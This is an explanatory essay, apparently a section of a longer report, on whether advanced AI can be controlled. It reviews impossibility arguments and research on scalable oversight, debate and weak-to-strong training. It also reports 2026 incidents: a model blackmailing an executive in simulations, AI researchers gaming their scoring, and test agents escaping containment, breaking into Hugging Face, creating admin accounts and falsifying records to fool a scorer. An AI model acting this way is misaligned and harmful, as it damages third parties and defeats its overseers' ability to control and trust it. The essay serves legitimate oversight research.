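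Another way to avoid the impossibility proof is to limit the program's time or memory. A program with M bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2^M different states. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the program halts, but for one million bits, a tiny memory by modern standards, the number of steps has about 301,000 digits. With a time limit and a known input, the check takes much less computation, because the checker can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But it has to do this for each input, and a 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has more possible forms than there are atoms in the observable universe.

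Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems that must halt, and checking each output as it appears. If a judge program rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a safe dummy answer. The filter makes the system slower and sometimes less accurate. It also needs a judge that can identify harmful outputs, but the overseers already had trouble telling whether a new drug design was harmful. If an agent calls a model repeatedly, the halting problem returns unless the whole loop has a limit too.

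They also suggest scoring a system by R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that maximised this score would eventually score higher by stopping. But developers would have to know that the system they trained does maximise it, which is the alignment problem again. A counter that the system cannot alter stops it more reliably but also interrupts long tasks.

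Gumbau Mezquita replies that even finite systems can be impractical to check. Chess has about 10^44 positions, so in principle a computer could work out the best move in every one. At a billion billion positions a second, this would take about three billion billion years. He concludes that no checker can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and fast in all cases. His argument fairly describes how much computation checking can require, but it concerns the worst cases, and he accepts that many particular checks may be easy.

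His second argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Even if a checker has approved the current version, no general method can decide in advance whether the next version will be safe. Developers could pause the system and check every new version before it runs, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Either rule would slow the system's improvement, perhaps enough for a less careful competitor to overtake it.

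He also claims that every practical checker that passes correct behaviour can be fooled, because it examines only a finite number of a system's responses. That is true of a checker that only tests behaviour, but one that analyses the code can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program's only instruction is to print a fixed sentence, the code is enough to establish its output for every input.

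Engineers verify particular programs by reading their code. They have proved that an operating system is correctly implemented, and they use similar methods for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that these methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and information about the whole world. CSER answers that a system could be very capable without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but chooses which ones for reasons that others can often understand.

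Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says "we would be toast" if the task were to control a machine that someone simply handed over. Developers choose the design, though, so they can choose one that they know how to verify. This is the best reply to the theorem, but it doesn't describe current practice well. Developers train frontier models on data instead of writing them line by line, and Fox concedes that many of the resulting models are black boxes. Switching to verifiable methods might greatly reduce capability.

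### Uncontrollable by definition

Some philosophers try to make the argument without computability. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues from the definition of "superintelligence" alone. A superintelligence is more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do, and anyone who does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

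The logic is valid, but the premise about who can limit a superintelligence, together with the definition, immediately implies that humans can't control one. A person who doubts the conclusion therefore has no reason to accept the premise. The premise is also false of other minds. Rudnick discusses a fungus that takes over the muscles of ants and makes them bite into a leaf, where they die and the fungus grows. Because the fungus controls a more intelligent creature, Rudnick restricts the premise to superintelligences, but concedes that the true reason they should be an exception is unknown.

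Rudnick avoids circularity to the extent that the premise has separate support. The main support is an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In a fair game, a person could beat it only by being at least as good, and Rudnick thinks controlling a superintelligence is a similar contest played across the whole world. Rudnick accepts that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while it had minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but counts both as cheating. In the larger contest, Rudnick recognises no rules except the laws of physics, so overseers are free to use both methods. They might also start with an enormous advantage, like a chess player whose opponent has only a king. Whether such advantages would be enough is an empirical question that cannot be settled by definition.

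Rudnick considers two other ways people might succeed. They could give a system good goals before it becomes superintelligent, and it might keep them, much as Gandhi would have refused to press a magic button that made him willing to kill. Or a superintelligence could agree to obey. Rudnick replies that neither is "significant" control, which must last as long as the system does, because the system might withdraw its consent or a cosmic ray might alter its memory and change its goals. But no controller, however intelligent, can rule out every accident for as long as a system exists. Almost nothing is under control by this standard, whether or not the system is more intelligent than its controller.

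Sawsan Haider explicitly sets a similar standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Haider is probably right, but people do not have complete control of cars, medicines or power stations either. A law requiring complete control before release would ban nearly all complex software, including programs far less capable than their users.

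## How well weaker overseers supervise stronger systems

The halting theorem rules out a checker that is never wrong, so it is more useful to measure how often overseers fail and how quickly that rate rises as the capability gap grows. Researchers have been trying to do this for several methods of scalable oversight, which aim to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system.

### When judging is easier than doing

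Most of these methods work only if an answer is easier to judge than to produce. Someone who needs an hour to solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, but drug designs and legal strategies are much harder to check.

Supervision is hardest when faults stay hidden, take years to appear, or can be recognised only by an expert. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably judge safe or dangerous to run. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models give answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. An overseer who could use these models as critics would be at much less of a disadvantage.

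### Oversight as a rated game

In April 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to calculate how badly outmatched an overseer is. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the overseen system's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

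    1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

The overseer's chance is 50 percent when the ratings are equal. If the system's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If it is 800 points higher, the chance is 1 in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and a model that is much more capable in general may not be much better at that game. The researchers therefore measured general ability and skill at the game separately. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They measured skill by having models play each other, and gave each model one rating as overseer and another as the overseen system.

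They expected skill to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, as it does in noughts and crosses. The slope of the line matters most for oversight. With a slope of one half, a 400-point gain in general ability adds only 200 points of skill.

They first tested this on a simple version of Nim. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each move of k with 5 − k. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the three stages, levelling off among models that had found the winning method. The fit was worse among the weaker models, possibly because Arena votes partly reflect how much people like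 an answer.

The researchers then chose four games that are closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a deliberately hidden fault. In Wargames, a monitor at a fictional company has to stop the company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

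General ability helped overseers more than their opponents in three of the four games. In Wargames and on the main set of Debate questions, the overseen side hardly improved. In the fourth game, Backdoor Code, the overseen side improved faster than the overseers. The more capable models produced working faults more often but were no better at hiding them. This is mildly encouraging, although the faults were simple and often obvious to people.

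### Nested oversight

People could also try to divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted system would check a slightly more capable one, which would then check a third. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that an overseer has a 600-point advantage in a game against an equally capable system, that each side's score in the game rises by one point for each point of general capability, and that the system to be checked is 800 points more capable than the overseer. In a single step, the system is 200 points ahead in the game and the overseer wins 24 percent of the time. If there are instead four steps, with each overseer checking a system 200 points more capable than itself, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 10 times in 11, so all four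 succeed about 68 percent of the time. But in a game that favours neither side, extra steps lower the chance of success. At a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only about 6 percent of the time (24 percent of 24 percent).

Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes to find the best number of steps for each game. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

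| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7 percent, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Their success rates are close to the 9 percent that the ordinary Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap, but this is a coincidence, because the same gap in general ability produces a different gap in skill in each game. The rates fall further as the gap in general ability widens.

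These results fall far short of the standard for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Even if nested oversight failed only 1 percent of the time, it would have about an even chance of failing at least once in 69 uses. They want researchers to estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which they call the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to an apocryphal story, Compton supported the first nuclear test after calculating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000. The four games do not provide such an estimate, and the researchers say it would have to come from more realistic tests.

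### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two copies of a system argue for opposite answers to a question, and each can attack the other's claims. A judge who may know much less about the subject reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, this training favors honest arguments. The judge only has to understand the point that decides the debate, not the whole subject.

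Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge is in roughly the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees does no better than chance.

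*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success for debate. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making the consultants more persuasive lowered it.

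However, the debaters' advantage was having the text, and Khan and colleagues describe the AI judges as otherwise equally capable. A debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, without the judge having to follow any difficult reasoning, but nobody can settle a dispute about a new drug that way. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer.

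Elasky and colleagues offer a good explanation for these mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's solution. In their version of debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single criticism brought most of the benefit and that later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

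Those experiments left the models unchanged, but the original proposal was to train systems by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers did this with a capable model in August 2026. One model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker one, which could solve only about two-thirds of them itself, decided which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model with an answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with the answer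 key.

An extra round of argument also compensated for an even weaker judge, so rebuttals may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found they did in use. But the critic needed a strict word limit. Without one, it soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably end with the judge being deceived unless developers take such precautions. They could see the problem because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions that most need oversight.

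Results with human judges are harder to interpret. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, compared with about 50 percent after a consultancy. Even with debate, they did only a little better than a coin toss. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, although that fall could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit to people carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

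### Weak-to-strong generalization

Developers could leave the judge as it is and hope that a strong system learns more from a weak teacher than the teacher knows. Similarly, a bright pupil may work out a rule of arithmetic and ignore the teacher's occasional mistakes. Burns and colleagues named this weak-to-strong generalization and tested it in four steps.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it the weak teacher.
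2. The teacher answered new questions, some of them wrongly.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers alone.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

The performance gap recovered is the student's improvement over the teacher, divided by the largest improvement possible. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and a copy of the student trained on correct answers scores 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

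Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a teacher at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct answers. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. The method did poorly at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to how companies teach models to behave. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

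They think the method works because the student already has the ability, and the teacher only has to show which ability to use. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed explanations. The student may have greater capacity, the training may limit how closely it can fit the teacher's answers, or the researchers may stop before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. If the last explanation is right, longer training could undo the benefit.

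Burns and colleagues also named two ways in which their test may be too easy. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing, with examples of good performance on these tasks, but no one has written examples of superhuman work. GPT-4 also had little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes. A future system would be able to predict human mistakes very well, and might learn to reproduce them because its human supervisors reward them.

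In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, AI systems did the research and improved greatly on the 2023 methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences, the kind of task that had gone badly in 2023, and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. The copies' best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

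However, the same report says that a method from the project brought no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. The AI researchers could also ask for their score as often as they liked, but calculating a score requires the correct answers, which nobody would have with a superhuman system. The project still needed people to check the work, because some of the AI researchers tried to game the scoring, and the human researchers caught and disqualified those entries.

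### How human judges go wrong

Debate and weak-to-strong training both assume that human errors are fairly random or that a good argument can correct them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how people judge an AI system they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". This setup is more realistic than one with a consultant who is wrong half the time, and it gives people a good reason to trust the system too much.

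In one study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and then discussed each question with a chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75 percent of the time. The participants started at about 55 percent and reached 71 percent with its help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the chatbot was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy.

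Perhaps participants in the first study had too little time, or nowhere to look things up. In the second study, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by the AI. Those with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74, so it made no real difference. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

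Earlier work was more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they talked to the chatbot for longer. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the chatbot. That strategy is sensible but stops working once the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

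Tiredness may add to these errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful as the number of cases grows. In the model, dangerous decisions go through unseen if the system refers too few, but the reviewer starts approving decisions without looking if it refers too many, so referring every decision is less safe than referring only some. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and the best number of referrals for real people is still unknown.

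### Setting caution to a target

An overseer who can't judge each action well may still be able to limit how often things go wrong. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a method for this. An AI agent suggests several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers scores them all, and an action gets a larger penalty the more its scores differ from those of the default. The method then picks the action with the highest value of

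    usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. After each action λ changes by η(h − α), where h is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η sets how fast the method reacts.

With η at 0.3 and α at 5 percent, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 is harmful, λ keeps rising until the agent takes only the safe default. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm rate can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

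Researchers tested the method on 300 real software repairs. Half the time, they told the agent to plant a security flaw in its most thorough repair. With no oversight, 55.0 percent of the accepted repairs contained such a flaw. With ten weaker overseers and a target of 5 percent, the share was 5.0 percent. Results were also close to other targets, at 1.3 percent for a target of 1 percent and 17.0 percent for a target of 20 percent.

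However, the method lowers the agent's success rate. The agent solved 29.0 percent of the problems without oversight, 14.3 percent with oversight at the 5 percent target, and 12.0 percent when it always took the safe default. Oversight at that target therefore kept only a small part of the benefit of the more thorough repairs. The guarantee holds even if the overseers are poor, because the agent then falls back on the default more often.

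The method depends on somebody finding out whether each action did harm. In the experiment, the researchers knew because they had ordered the flaws themselves. If a real flaw went unnoticed, the method would count the action as harmless and become slightly less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that it can handle delayed reports and random errors, but say that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

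### What carries over to real systems

The games and experiments differ from real deployments in ways that could make oversight look either too hard or too easy. Engels and colleagues told models to play the opponent, but a model might be worse at a real escape than at a simulated one, or it might try harder. Their overseers mostly saw a conversation or a short program, while a company can investigate a suspicious system for weeks. Evidence from real deployments is scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using such a scalable oversight method in production.

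The ratings are also a weak basis for predictions about superintelligence. The researchers fitted straight lines to models from early 2025 or before, which newer models have overtaken, and nobody knows whether the lines continue. Overseers can catch up if the systems they oversee reach their maximum rating first, but the gap keeps growing if the overseers reach theirs first. Ratings based on people's votes may also become unreliable once people can no longer judge a system's answers. The figure of 9 or 10 percent is therefore best read as a warning about a moderate gap in a few games.

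Overseers may have advantages that the ratings leave out. They can choose the task, and Engels and colleagues advise picking tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which more ability helps the overseer most. Developers can also look inside a model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe methods that find patterns of activity linked to ideas such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. These methods may fail if the dangerous behaviour has no stable, distinct pattern.

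There can also be many overseers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting an AI's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Ten independent checks that each miss half of all false claims would together miss about one in a thousand. But independent checks are hard to get. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always failed together. They tentatively conclude that many alignment methods share weaknesses.

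Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but that groups of AI judges showed no significant gain, even when they were larger. When the AI judges in a group were all alike, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong one. Mixed groups showed the opposite pattern, so a few different overseers may be more useful than many copies of one.

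Finally, overseers control the computers, the electricity and the permission to act, and using that control may take very little intelligence. In a simulation in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent crossed a grid with patches of lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's task and, when asked for help, picked any move that avoided the lava. Together they learned to finish the task without accidents. But the human could step in only when the agent asked, because the researchers wanted to study what makes an agent defer. The result therefore depended much less on the human's ability than on the agent's willingness to ask.

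## Whether an AI system would try to escape, and what the 2026 incidents showed

Gaps in oversight matter much less if AI systems never try to use them. Premise 3 in the argument for restraint is that some systems will have reason to try. The best-known answer is a dilemma in McGinnis's Law & Liberty essay, which divides threatening AI systems into malevolent and indifferent ones. A malevolent system would need a will to power, which he considers a product of evolution. An indifferent system would wipe people out by accident while doing something else. McGinnis finds this even stranger, because the system would have to be superintelligent yet unaware of the context of its own work.

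The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a fuller version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself comes from elsewhere: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people imagine ruthless machines because the most intelligent creatures they know evolved through competition. He also argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so a machine that flooded a town because someone had told it to maintain the water level behind a dam would not be very intelligent.

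Both men leave out a system that understands people well, bears them no ill will, and gets in their way because it is pursuing a different goal. The case for taking such a system seriously rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for the same means, and on orthogonality, the claim that intelligence does not determine goals.

### Why an ordinary goal might be enough

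In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to get more computing power so that it could win more. Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that staying in operation, keeping its present goals, becoming more capable and gathering resources would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals.

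Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes are ranked at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten, so staying on is better under nine goals in ten. With n outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share of goals under which staying on is better is n/(n + 1).

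A system may have a reason to avoid being switched off, but one too weak to make it defy its overseers. Suppose a system cares only about finishing its task. If it cooperates, it finishes with probability c. If it tries to evade its overseers, it succeeds and finishes with probability s, and otherwise they switch it off. Evasion is the better choice only if s is greater than c. If overseers interrupt one task in five, c is 80 percent, so the system should cooperate unless s is higher than that. But if the task is impossible by permitted means, c is zero, and evasion is the better choice if it has any chance of success.

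The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an agent with random desires would lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open. He found no general bias towards the other items on the list, including gathering resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

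A simpler objection is that developers do not pick goals at random. Even if nine in ten possible goals favoured staying on, the systems that companies build might all have goals from the remaining tenth. Developers can also try to build limits into a goal, such as stopping when told to. Omohundro allowed for this by describing his drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. The theorem therefore can't establish how often trained systems will resist shutdown, which depends on what training does to them.

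### Understanding a wish without sharing it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A good swindler, for example, knows exactly what the victim wants and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

Pinker's first point is almost the same thesis. If intelligence is separate from goals, a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, but it need not want what its owners want either. His argument about the flooded town shows that an intelligent machine would know that people object to floods, but not that it would care about their objections.

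Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Skill at reaching given goals is compatible with any goal, but a machine able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which they think includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. This is a serious objection to the claim that a superintelligence could keep any goal. It is only partly reassuring, though, because people who reconsider a goal usually judge it by other things they already want, and a machine might do the same. A machine also needs only skill at reaching given goals to break into a computer system.

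Pinker also replied that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would hardly hand it control without testing it first. Developers do test their systems, but the 2026 breaches happened during those tests.

### What training teaches a system to want

Developers subject AI models to a kind of selection, although machines have no evolutionary past. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might come to pursue what its users want or what the grader rewards. The two goals are hard to tell apart because a grader normally rewards roughly what users want.

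*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

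This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards doing what its grader rewards, since the versions came from different points in a single run. It is weaker evidence about products on sale, because companies add safety training and what real graders reward doesn't usually conflict openly with what users want. Although the result has nothing to do with a will to power, a model that pursues a high score can have a reason to get around the people who control the scoring.

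Researchers have also put models in invented situations where the models' goals conflict with their overseers' plans. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a study of 16 models working as assistants in fictional companies, where some learned that they were about to be replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave it few alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in everyday use. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but warned that they might have known about the test. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

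### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether its models could exploit security flaws in software. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work by themselves with tools such as a command line. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

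Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees examples of both. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test. They decide that the test can continue. |
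| 5–6 July | After an internal service fails, staff discover that it has been under the agents' control. They take it offline and restrict access. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system has attacked it. |
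| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to agents acting against its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents nine days after the main attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools. Henrys' *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue as saying that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging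 Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including some that belonged to its security monitoring.

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, blocked outside network access from the research environment and began rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised. It removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version running. It told the makers of the software about the flaws the agents had found. Its longer-term plan includes stricter isolation, regular automated attacks on its own defences, closer monitoring of what agents write as they reason, and a central incident team.

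### How many agents took part

Some news reports gave the wrong number of agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Early ones, such as Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), described a single agent that freed itself and went on to attack the company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described thousands of agents working together.

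The best figures come from three investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their senders and estimated that their records covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

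If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 that took part in the attack were 3.5 percent of them. That low share is not very reassuring, because most of the others never found the message board, and agents that knew about the attack usually helped. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

### Why the agents joined

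OpenAI first said that the models had been looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

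The agents were wrong about the scorer, but their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Some spoiled their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. The agents knowingly exceeded their limits to get a better score. This fits neither half of McGinnis's dilemma, because they showed no wish to hurt Hugging Face and did not misunderstand their instructions.

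Impossible tasks made this more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody can solve about 30 to 40 percent of its tasks in the intended way, and the agents most often came to the message board from such tasks. An agent given such a task had nothing to gain by keeping to the rules. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Similarly, in the earliest case, in May, an agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. A few days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing protein file.

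Training probably contributed as well. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Axios describes a training run in which models learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, and sometimes received a reward for it. One model copied the answer it was supposed to work out and got full credit. The work of Højmark and colleagues would lead one to expect this pattern, but nobody has shown that the research model pursued scores for their own sake. A general habit of finishing the job by any means would produce much the same behavior.

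The agents tried to conceal things. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained false entries, all of them small tests of a method for disguising what an agent had done. Yet Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer. This difference may matter less in practice, since a record that fools an automatic scorer could also fool a person who relies on it.

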